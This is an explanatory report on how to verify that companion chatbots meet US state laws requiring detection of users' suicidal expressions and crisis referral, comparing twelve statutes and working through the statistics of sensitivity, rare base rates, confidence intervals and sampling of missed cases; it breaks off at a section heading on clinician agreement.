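# Verifying that a chatbot meets a legal duty to detect users in crisis

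## What the laws require and how detection is measured

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds continuing, human-like conversations with a user, who may come to treat it as a friend, partner or confidant. Several US states allow companies or people to offer these chatbots only if they have a protocol, a documented procedure for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Those who offer the chatbots are called operators. The response normally includes a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a hotline, text line or other crisis service. In the United States, this is usually the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which anyone can call or text.

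The laws date from 2025 and 2026. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, links them to lawsuits alleging that minors harmed themselves or died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. More laws may follow, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026.

These laws make permission to operate depend on the behaviour of a probabilistic system. Some duties in the same statutes are easy to check. For example, an inspector can open the app and see whether it tells users they are talking to an AI. Detection is harder to check because users express suicidal thoughts in countless ways, and because a language model generates its replies by sampling, so the same message can produce a referral one time and not the next. A chatbot therefore detects crisis expressions at some rate.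 Anyone who wants to show that an operator meets the duty has to estimate that rate or argue that the law does not require anyone to know it.

### New York and California

Section 1701 of New York's General Business Law prohibits operators from providing an AI companion unless it contains a protocol to take "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) or expressions of self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). At a minimum, the protocol must detect such expressions and, "upon detection", give the user a notification that refers them to 988, a crisis text line or another appropriate service.

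The scope of the word "reasonable" is open to argument. An operator can contend that it applies to the whole protocol, so that missing a message is not a breach if the operator's efforts were sound. A plaintiff can reply that the list of minimum contents includes "detection" without a qualifier.

California's SB 243 added section 22602(b) to the state's Business and Professions Code. Under that section, an operator may let a chatbot converse with users only if it maintains a protocol to stop the chatbot from giving them content about suicide, suicidal thoughts or self-harm (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol must include a referral if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The word "detect" appears in section 22603, on annual reports, but not in this condition. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention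 how many referral notifications they issued in the previous year and what protocols they have to "detect, remove, and respond to" suicidal ideation by users.

Section 22603 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the statute defines none of those words. The requirement has no date of its own and could be either a standing duty or a rule for compiling the reports. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) lists it with the safety protocol, which suggests that it is a standing duty and has applied since the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

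The two statutes also differ in what triggers a referral. In New York the trigger is the system detecting suicidal ideation, while in California it is the user expressing it. If a user expresses suicidal ideation and the system misses it, a dispute in New York would be about whether the operator made reasonable efforts to detect it. In California the missing referral would itself be at issue, though the operator could still argue that it complied by maintaining the referral protocol the statute requires.

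### Twelve state laws compared

In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion-bot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect during 2027. Counts vary a little with the method. In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app company's website, Moen (2026) included only statutes readable on official sites and counted twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states.

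The twelve laws vary in their wording on detection, though Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, describe all of them as requiring protocols that detect suicidal expressions. Five states (New York, Washington, Oregon, Connecticut and Georgia) put detection into the operating duty itself. Washington's HB 2225, as Gluck quotes it, requires "reasonable methods for identifying" expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) has nearly the same phrase. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) require evidence-based methods of detection.

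In the other states, the duty to detect is implied or appears outside the main clause. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2026), a bill that passed with amendments, allows a companion model to operate only with a protocol for "addressing" possible suicidal ideation, including a referral as soon as the system detects it. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires a protocol for responding to prompts about suicide or self-harm, and mentions detection only in its list of what operators must report from 2028.

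The Nebraska Legislature's *LB525* (2026), the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* and the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) use nearly identical wording to require operators to adopt a protocol for responding to user prompts about self-harm or suicide and to make reasonable efforts to refer users to help. None makes the protocol a condition of operating. A Nebraska Legislature committee statement describes the duty to respond as a protocol that "detects" such prompts, which suggests that its drafters saw detection as part of responding.

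The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes a duty to implement a protocol for user prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm. The act's fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), adds that the protocol must refer the user to a crisis service provider.

The table is based on the statutory texts, except for three states. The Washington entry relies on Gluck's quotations, the Rhode Island entry on the bill before its last amendments, and the Colorado entry on the official summary and Tobey and colleagues.

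| State | Applies from | Condition of operating? | What the protocol must do | Wording on method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force | Yes | Detect, address, refer | Reasonable efforts |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Prevent harmful content, refer | Evidence-based methods for measuring ideation |
| Hawaii | In force | No | Respond, refer | Reasonable efforts to refer; evidence-based methods for measuring ideation and self-harm risk |
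| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | The summary lists a plain duty | Respond, refer, escalate | None in the summary |
| Connecticut | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Detect, refer, refer again if the risk recurs | Evidence-based methods; clinical best practices for the repeat referral |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Detect, refer, intervene further if the user continues | Evidence-based methods; clinical best practices for the further intervention |
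| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Address, refer on detection | None |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Detect, address, refer | Reasonable methods |
| Georgia | 1 July 2027 | Yes | Detect, address, refer, escalate | Reasonable methods |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 1 July 2027 | No | Respond, refer | Reasonable efforts to refer |

Laws in Oregon, Hawaii, California and Connecticut all contain clinical language, though Tobey and colleagues single out only the first two states for it. Colorado's bill may contain it too. The advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) described the bill as mandating evidence-based response protocols, but the official summary does not use that phrase.

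How an operator should comply with the "evidence-based" requirement is unclear. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting, outside clinical settings, who intends self-harm or suicide. This is a problem for Oregon, whose law extends to "intent". It matters less for statutes that cover only expressions, since recognising that someone has written about suicide is easier than predicting what they will do.

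Tobey and colleagues also find escalation duties in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon. Georgia requires procedures for "repeated or severe crisis indicators". Oregon requires "additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal or self-harm ideation after a referral. Gluck observes that Oregon's law does not define the term. Connecticut has a similar duty. If the chatbot detects another expression of risk after a referral, it must refer the user to mental health services in a manner consistent with clinical best practices. A system must keep track of earlier referrals to meet these duties, so a test of single messages cannot show whether an operator complies.

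The laws differ on what the system should detect. Rhode Island's bill covers "possible" suicidal ideation, while Connecticut's act covers only expressions "clearly indicating a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. Washington includes eating disorders, and Idaho leaves out self-harm. Georgia's protocol is for "severe harm", which the act defines as significant injury, and for related emotional crises. Whether it applies to a user who has suicidal thoughts but no injury depends on how courts read the two phrases together. A vague remark about not wanting to be around could count as a crisis expression in Rhode Island but not in Connecticut, so a detection rate measured under one definition does not apply under another.

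None of the detection or response clauses described here sets a numerical error rate, and Colorado's official summary includes none. Hanson reports that no law sets a threshold for ending a conversation either, though such a threshold would not limit how many crises a chatbot may miss. Regulators could still set numerical standards. Iowa's attorney general must adopt rules to administer the act, Georgia's may do so, and Colorado's has already proposed rules on related duties.

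Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots as of 25 October 2026. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 federal budget act after a 99-to-1 Senate vote, according to crypto.news' *georgia ai chatbot bill heads to governor* (2026).

### Three readings of compliance

An operator that claims to comply could mean that it has a protocol, that it made reasonable efforts, or that its system performs at a stated level. The statutes give some support to each meaning, and each needs different evidence.

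If having a protocol is enough to comply, the operator can prove compliance with documents. The operator produces the protocol, shows when it came into use and points to the passage that covers each item on the statute's list. This reading fits well with the duty to "adopt" a protocol in Nebraska, Iowa and Idaho, and with California's verb "maintains". It fits Washington's law less well, because the operator must maintain and implement the protocol, and a document alone cannot prove implementation. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* recommends objective, testable requirements and gives the duty to maintain a protocol as an example. That duty is testable, but an operator can meet it with a chatbot that misses most of its users' crises.

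Verifying reasonable efforts requires a record of what the operator did: which methods it chose and on whose advice, what it tested before release, what the tests found, and how it responded when it learned of failures. The practice of comparable operators also matters because it shows what was feasible. This standard fits the largest group of detection clauses, including those of New York, Washington and Georgia by their express terms and arguably those of Oregon and Connecticut, where the duty applies to the methods. Measured performance is one part of the evidence. A poor result does not prove a breach if no better method was available, but an operator that never measured anything will struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable.

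Under a performance reading, the system would have to detect at least a certain share of crisis expressions and wrongly flag no more than a certain share of other conversations. Operators would show compliance with error rates estimated on cases that resemble real use, and would report how uncertain those estimates are. No state has written such figures into its detection clause. Some wording, taken literally, would require the system to catch every case. Connecticut's protocol must use evidence-based methods to detect "any" expression that clearly indicates a risk, and Rhode Island's bill calls for a notification when "any" such expression occurs. No probabilistic system detects everything, so a literal reading would put every operator in breach, and courts will probably look for a more workable one.

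The choice of reading affects how much a company could owe. California and Oregon let an injured person recover at least $1,000 per violation. Lacking a protocol would be one continuing violation, but on a performance reading each missed message might count separately. Georgia allows up to $10,000 per knowing violation and treats each day as a separate violation for each affected user. Rhode Island's bill allows up to $15,000 per day. Both count by the day, which suits a missing protocol better than a missed message.

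Collecting evidence about efforts or performance reduces users' privacy. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *AI Companions* (2026) supported that state's bill, but raised concerns about the open-ended term "protocol" and urged caution about any protocol requiring continued monitoring of conversations or retention of logs. Without some logs, though, an outsider can learn little about how detection works with real users. Hanson sees the same conflict and notes that conclusions about a user's mental state can themselves be protected health data under state privacy laws.

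### From expression to referral

In everyday use, "detection" covers four steps, and a system can pass one and fail the next: the user expresses something, the system recognises it, the system responds, and the user receives a referral.

Detection depends on what the user writes or says. A user who conceals every suicidal thought gives the system nothing to detect, and statutes that refer to expressions, prompts or input do not obviously cover that case. Users may also express suicidal thoughts indirectly, through hints, jokes, song lyrics or remarks whose meaning depends on something they wrote an hour earlier.

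To recognise a crisis, the operator can run a classifier, a separate model that scores each message for signs of crisis and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Or it can rely on the chatbot's own language model to recognise the crisis and reply accordingly. A tester can inspect a classifier's flags directly, but with the second design has to infer from the reply what the model recognised. Hanson gives an example of failed recognition from tests of language models. A user mentioned wondering about death lately, without saying how or when, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Hanson reports that such models do much better when users state their intention outright.

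A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still fail to make a referral. It may reply with concern and ask what happened, but never mention a crisis service. Oregon's law requires the referral to include contact information and a hyperlink for 988, so a reply that merely suggests calling a hotline is not enough. The user may also never see a referral that the system issues, for instance because the notification fails to load or appears after the user has closed the app. California's and Oregon's annual reports count the referrals that operators issue or provide, so they leave out the expressions of crisis that a system failed to recognise.

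Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose that a system recognises 90 percent of crisis expressions, attaches a proper referral to 95 percent of those it recognises, and successfully displays 98 percent of the referrals. The share of crisis expressions after which the user sees a referral is then

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

or about 84 in 100, although no single step fails more than one time in ten.

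A chatbot can also refer users in crisis without detecting them, by printing the 988 number beneath every reply. Such a banner arguably satisfies California's referral clause, but it would not meet New York's detection requirement.

### Measuring the errors

To measure how well a system detects users in crisis, a tester needs conversations where it is known whether the user was in crisis. Usually, clinicians read the conversations and make that judgement, which is called the reference standard. The tester then compares the system's answers with the reference standard. The table shows an invented result for 100 conversations.

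| | System flags it | System does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a crisis expression | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Contains none | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 conversations contain a crisis expression, so the base rate is 10 percent. The system detects eight of these and misses two, which are false negatives. Its sensitivity, the share of real crises it detects, is 80 percent.

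Of the 90 conversations without a crisis expression, the system correctly leaves 81 unflagged, so its specificity is 81/90, or 90 percent. The other nine are false positives, and their users may receive a referral, a refusal or an interruption they did not need.

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that involve a real crisis. Here it is 8/17, about 47 percent, so more than half of the flags are wrong even though the specificity is 90 percent. The value depends on the base rate as well as the system, so it would be lower for the same system if a smaller share of conversations involved a crisis.

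Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of crisis detection. The system in the table is right 89 times out of 100, while a system that never flagged anything, and so missed every crisis, would be right 90 times.

The detection rate also depends on what is counted. If a user makes five suicidal remarks in one conversation and the system flags only the last, its detection rate is 100% by conversation but 20% by message. The clauses on detection do not specify whether to count messages, conversations or users, so two operators with identical systems could publish very different figures and both be accurate.

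The column headings also determine what the table measures. With the heading "system flags it", the table measures recognition, the second step in the chain. If the tester replaces that heading with "user receives a referral", the same arithmetic measures the chain from expression to referral. An operator could correctly report a sensitivity of 80 percent for its classifier while fewer than 80 percent of its users in crisis see a hotline number.

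## What statistics says about rare cases and sample size

Real crises are much rarer than the one in every ten conversations in the invented table above. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is only a rough guide to companion chatbots, because ChatGPT is a general assistant. Most of the state laws also cover suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the base rate under them could be higher.

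### Why most flags can be wrong

If a companion chatbot has a million weekly users and a base rate of 0.15 percent, 1,500 users express a crisis in one week and 998,500 do not. A detection system with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, both counted per user, would detect 1,425 of the users in crisis and miss 75. It would also wrongly flag 1 percent of the others, or 9,985 people. Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flagged users would be in crisis, a positive predictive value of about 12 percent.

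The general formula, with p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, is

positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The term s × p is the share of all users who are in crisis and flagged. The term (1 − c) × (1 − p) is the share who are flagged but not in crisis. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so even a small false-positive rate applies to nearly all users.

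Specificity therefore affects the predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the false positives to about 999 and raises the predictive value from 12 to about 59 percent. Raising sensitivity from 95 to 100 percent instead would raise it only to 13 percent.

The table shows the predictive value of a system with 95 percent sensitivity at three base rates.

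| Base rate | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (the example) | 12% | 59% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 50% (a test set with as many crises as non-crises) | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row shows that results from a balanced test set can be misleading. An operator could truthfully report that 99 percent of flags were correct on such a set, even though 88 percent of the same system's flags were wrong in use.

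Researchers trying to predict suicide have faced this problem for years. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict who will die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. Specificity was 91 to 95 percent and sensitivity 45 to 82 percent, depending on the outcome and the study design. The predictive value, meaning the share of people classed as high risk who went on to have the outcome, was only 6 to 17 percent. Spittal and colleagues calculated that it would fall to about 0.1 percent if an algorithm of this quality were used to predict suicide in the general population. They concluded that such algorithms are not accurate enough for screening, and they criticised studies that compare equal numbers of cases and controls because that design inflates the predictive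 value.

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* illustrates this trade-off with one of these algorithms, tested on 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behaviour. At 90 percent specificity, the model correctly flagged 19 of the 52 and wrongly flagged 751 other patients. With a lower threshold, it correctly flagged 47 but produced 3,914 false positives.

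In *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) explain the difficulty using the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that the person is a real case by this ratio. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right, and Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that suicide prediction can reach such values. At 0.15 percent, the required ratio is about 666, so a tool with 95 percent sensitivity would need a specificity of roughly 99.86 percent.

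Recognising a crisis expression is easier than predicting behaviour, so a chatbot's likelihood ratio can be much higher, but the same arithmetic applies. OpenAI likewise says its own system has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. How much a false positive matters depends on the response, since showing a hotline number burdens the user less than calling the police.

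### How many crisis cases a claim needs

Rarity also makes sensitivity hard to measure, since only crisis cases count towards it. If a system's true sensitivity is s, the probability that it detects all of n independent crisis cases is sⁿ. A system with 95 percent sensitivity would detect all of 10 cases about 60 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 10 cases is weak support for a claim that sensitivity is above 95 percent. The same system would detect all of 59 cases less than 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 59 cases supports that claim at 95 percent confidence.

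To find the number for any other claim, solve sⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(s)

For "above 99 percent," the formula gives 299 cases. For a recall of 80 percent, it gives 14, the same number as in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a paper on software that searches documents for lawsuits.

If the system misses some cases, the tester needs the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit L is the sensitivity at which a result this good or better would have a probability of exactly 5 percent. With one miss in n cases, L solves

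Lⁿ + n × (1 − L) × Lⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The left side is the probability of no misses plus the probability of one. Each further miss adds another binomial term. For 58 detections in 59 cases, L is about 92 percent, so with a single miss the tester can no longer claim 95 percent. The table shows how many cases the tester needs, at 95 percent confidence, if the system misses none, one or two.

| Claim | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
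|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Sensitivity above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester must set the number of cases in advance. A tester who plans for 59 cases, sees a miss and continues to 93 gives a system with 95 percent sensitivity two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly passing it from about 5 to about 7.5 percent.

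These numbers are for a one-sided claim, that sensitivity is above some level. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so it requires perfect scores on 72 and 368 cases instead of 59 and 299. If a system detects 285 of 300 cases, the two-sided exact interval runs from 91.9 to 97.2 percent. A rule that requires "95 percent confidence" should specify whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

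A small test can also fail good systems. A system with a true sensitivity of 97 percent, above the claimed 95 percent, would get through 59 cases without a miss only about 17 percent of the time. A larger test that allows a few misses distinguishes good systems from bad ones more reliably.

The choice of formula for a confidence interval matters most when the score is near perfect. The textbook formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that this interval shrinks to zero width when a system gets everything right. A tester who used it would then report a sensitivity of 100 percent with no uncertainty, even after only three cases. In their simulations with 100 test questions, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

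*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with 30 positive cases and a recall of 88 percent. The textbook interval runs from 76.3 to 99.6 percent, and the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, from 71.9 to 95.5 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also reports the best scores for Wilson and for Jeffreys, a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. The extra width is arguably an advantage for a legal claim, because the exact interval's coverage never falls below the stated confidence level.

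Finding the cases is the most laborious part. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, a random draw has to include about 39,000 users to yield 59 in crisis, and about 200,000 to yield 299. If a clinician needed five minutes per user, the larger review would take more than 16,000 hours. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) states the general rule that the sample needed to estimate recall grows in inverse proportion to prevalence. Testers therefore usually write or select crisis cases instead of waiting for them to turn up, although the result then depends on how closely those cases resemble real ones.

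*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 conversations picked at random from 20,000, without seeing the automatic systems' results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A language model that the team used as a judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The judge also flagged five of the other 594, so 6 of its 11 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 55 percent.

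Six out of six is a sensitivity of 100 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 54.1 to 100 percent. Stamatis and colleagues also report that failures to offer resources affect at most 0.5 percent of conversations. They used the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. Under this rule, if an event does not occur in n trials, the upper 95 percent limit on its rate is about 3/n, here 3/600. Only about 1 percent of the conversations contained a crisis, so a failure rate of 0.5 percent of all conversations would mean that half of the crises went without a referral. Stamatis and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of recall, but a regulator who saw "below 0.5 percent" in a summary could easily read it that way.

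### Why reviewing flagged users is not enough

An operator could save effort by having clinicians review only the users whom the system flags. In the example, the clinicians would read the conversations of 11,410 users and confirm 1,425 crises, which would give them the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. They would find the same 1,425 crises whether the system had missed 75 others, for a sensitivity of 95 percent, or 1,425 others, for a sensitivity of 50 percent.

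Medical researchers know a milder form of this problem as partial verification bias. It arises when doctors check only some patients against the reference standard and the test result influences whom they check. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give the example of an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, and doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. The scan is normal for the other 400, and doctors biopsy 40 of them and find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91 percent.

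The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 checked patients with abnormal scans have cancer, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans do. If 5 of 40 checked patients with normal scans have it, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans do. The scan found about 67 of 117 cancers, so its corrected sensitivity is 57 percent. The method assumes that, within each group, the choice of whom to check was unrelated to who was ill. An operator would break this assumption by checking only those unflagged users who had complained.

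The corrected figure also depends on very few people. If there had been 2 cancers among the 40 checked normal scans instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 percent. With 1 it would be 87 percent, and with none it would be 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent, but one more missed patient would have lowered it to 70 percent.

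A chatbot operator is in a worse position because misses are so rare. In the example, 75 of the 988,590 unflagged users are in crisis. A clinician who reviewed 10,000 unflagged users at random would find 0.76 misses on average, and would find none about 47 percent of the time. The operator would then estimate the sensitivity at 100 percent. One miss would lower the estimate to 94 percent, and two would lower it to 88 percent. Even after finding none, the operator could rule out only a sensitivity below about 83 percent, since by the rule of three there might still be nearly 300 misses among the unflagged users.

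### Sampling unflagged users by score

The remedy is to check more cases where misses are likely. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define it. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) developed a method for measuring it in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They started with a simple keyword filter for toxic comments, which classified nearly 95 percent of all comments correctly but found only 33 percent of the toxic ones. To measure the second figure with less labelling, they used a separate classifier's scores to divide the comments the filter let through into bands, then had a sample from each band labelled.

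For a chatbot, a model would score every unflagged user for signs of crisis. The operator would sort the users into bands by score, and clinicians would review a larger share of the high bands than of the low ones. Each miss they found would count as the number of users in its band divided by the number reviewed in that band. The table applies this to the 75 misses in the example, with an invented distribution across three bands and the same total of 10,000 reviews.

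| Score band | Unflagged users | Misses in the band | Users reviewed | Misses the review should find | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Low | 888,590 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 178 |

The weighted total averages 75, the true number. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 41, compared with 86 for a simple random sample of the same size. The estimated number of misses is unbiased even if the score is poor, because clinicians decide who was in crisis and the score is used only to choose which cases they review. The sensitivity calculated from this estimate is a ratio, and *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes that such ratios are biased, though the bias is small in this example.

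Gains of this size are realistic. Wei and colleagues' best design reduced labelling by up to half. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling from ten bands reduced the spread of the estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014.

The weak point is the low band, which contains only 5 of the 75 misses but accounts for about half of the variance. In 97 weeks out of 100, the reviewers find no misses there. In the other three, they find a miss that counts as 178 users, and the estimated sensitivity drops from about 95 to about 85 percent. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes this problem at YouTube, which uses the same approach to estimate how many videos break its rules. When a sample happens to contain few or no violations from a low-score region, the calculated interval is too narrow. Sampling less from such regions makes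 these samples more common.

An interval that does not rely on the score would be wide. Even if 5,000 reviews in the low band find no misses, the rule of three allows for about 530 in that band. Sensitivity could then be as low as 70 percent, even if the other two bands matched expectations exactly. That is a weaker guarantee than the 83 percent from a simple random sample that found no misses. An operator cannot use stratified sampling to prove that the score works, although it gives a better estimate when the score does work.

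This limitation is serious for crisis detection because the messages a system misses are often ones it cannot interpret. If the operator sorts users by the score of the classifier that missed them, a user who hinted indirectly at suicide may fall in the lowest band. It is better to sort users with a different model.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared ways of choosing which cases to label when a classifier rarely errs. The results depended on the score used. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1 percent, combining bands with score-based sampling was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer data set, sampling by a badly aligned score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bands corrected this.

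As a safeguard, Liu recommends drawing a fixed part of the sample at random from everyone, whatever their score. If that part is one fifth, no case can count for more than five times what it would in a purely random sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest runs every day. It gives every item at least a small chance of selection, reports how many equally weighted items the sample is worth, and warns staff when a few heavily weighted items dominate an estimate. The system uses a language model in place of most human reviewers, which brings back the base-rate problem. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1 percent of the rest as violations, about half of the items it flags don't break the rule.

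Stamatis and colleagues also checked conversations just below their threshold. They ran their judge four times on each conversation and normally required three flags. For one batch, they followed up the 318 conversations with only one or two flags and found none in which Ash had failed to offer help. This is good evidence about conversations just below the threshold, but for those the judge never flagged, they had only the random sample of 600.

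### Messages, conversations and users

All these figures depend on what is counted. OpenAI's 0.15 percent is a share of users. Its estimate for messages is only 0.05 percent, even though that figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. The base rate per message is lower because a user in crisis also sends many messages about other things.

Error rates also change when they are counted per user instead of per message, with the miss rate falling and the false positive rate rising. Suppose a system has a 60 percent chance of detecting each crisis message, independently of the others. A user who sends five such messages has a 99 percent chance of being detected at least once, though perhaps late. False positives also accumulate. If the specificity is 99.9 percent per message and each user sends 100 messages a week, about 9.5 percent of users who are not in crisis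 receive at least one false flag. Among a million users, that is about 95,000 people, compared with 999 if the same specificity applies per user. With 1,425 real detections, the predictive value would fall from 59 to 1.5 percent. In reality, false flags cluster on certain users, such as someone writing a crime novel, so fewer users would be affected.

Clustering also reduces the amount of evidence in a sample. The formula sⁿ holds only for independent cases, and messages from one user are not independent. People have their own ways of writing, and a system that misses someone's first oblique remark will probably miss the next. Anglin applies a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

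design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (B − 1)ρ, where B is the number of messages per user. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results are within one user, from 0 if they are no more alike than results from different users to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. For example, 300 crisis messages from 30 users, ten from each, are equivalent to about 158 independent cases if ρ is 0.1. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55, fewer than the 59 needed to support a claim of 95 percent.

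If the system misses nothing, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate ρ or make the correction. The safe course is to use one randomly chosen crisis message, or one overall result, per user, which means the 59 cases have to come from 59 people.

A chatbot's replies to the same message vary, so a single reply is limited evidence of how it handles that message. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produced at least one harmful reply to many more queries than a single attempt would suggest, even from models considered safe. Repeating a test message shows how consistently the chatbot handles it but does not add new cases, so 59 good replies to one message support a claim about that message only.

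### Weak subgroups behind a good average

A sensitivity of 95 percent need not apply to everyone. Suppose that 90 percent of the 1,500 users in crisis express it openly and the system detects 99 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are indirect and the system detects 59 percent. The average is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.95

About 61 of the 75 misses are among the 150 indirect users. A random sample of 59 crisis cases would include only about six of these users, too few to show the difference with any confidence.

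In the Ash study, reviewers confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury that the safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, and the three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. Laws such as New York's cover both self-harm and suicidal thoughts, so an operator that reports only a combined rate could conceal a weakness in detecting one of them.

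Bowyer and colleagues argue that testers should analyse each sub-task separately, and that a large total sample does not make up for small samples within sub-tasks. Dobi and colleagues show that one weighted sample can be broken down in many ways, such as by country, but the smaller groups still contain fewer cases. To claim a sensitivity above 95 percent for each of five groups, a tester needs at least 59 crisis cases from each, or 295 in total, with no misses. A system that detects 99 percent of crises in every group would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all five tests, so the tester would need larger samples that allow a few misses. If a group makes up a tenth of all users in crisis, a tester would have to draw about 390,000 users at random to find even 59 crisis cases from that group.

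## Tests on fixed cases labelled by clinicians

If testers write or select cases in advance, they can give the same cases to every system and each new version. Clinicians label each case, for instance as "suicidal thoughts with a plan" or "no crisis", and testers score the system's answers against these labels.

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from the discussion site Reddit, labelled by four mental health professionals, so its cases contain the language of real people in distress. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses messages that licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote for imagined users, which can cover situations that seldom appear in public posts.

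If the system only has to choose a label, the tester scores it by comparing its choice with the clinicians' label. If it writes a reply, someone has to judge the reply, usually against a list of things a good reply should contain. Choosing a label tests only recognition, whereas a reply also shows whether the user would get a referral.

### The Columbia scale and agreement between clinicians

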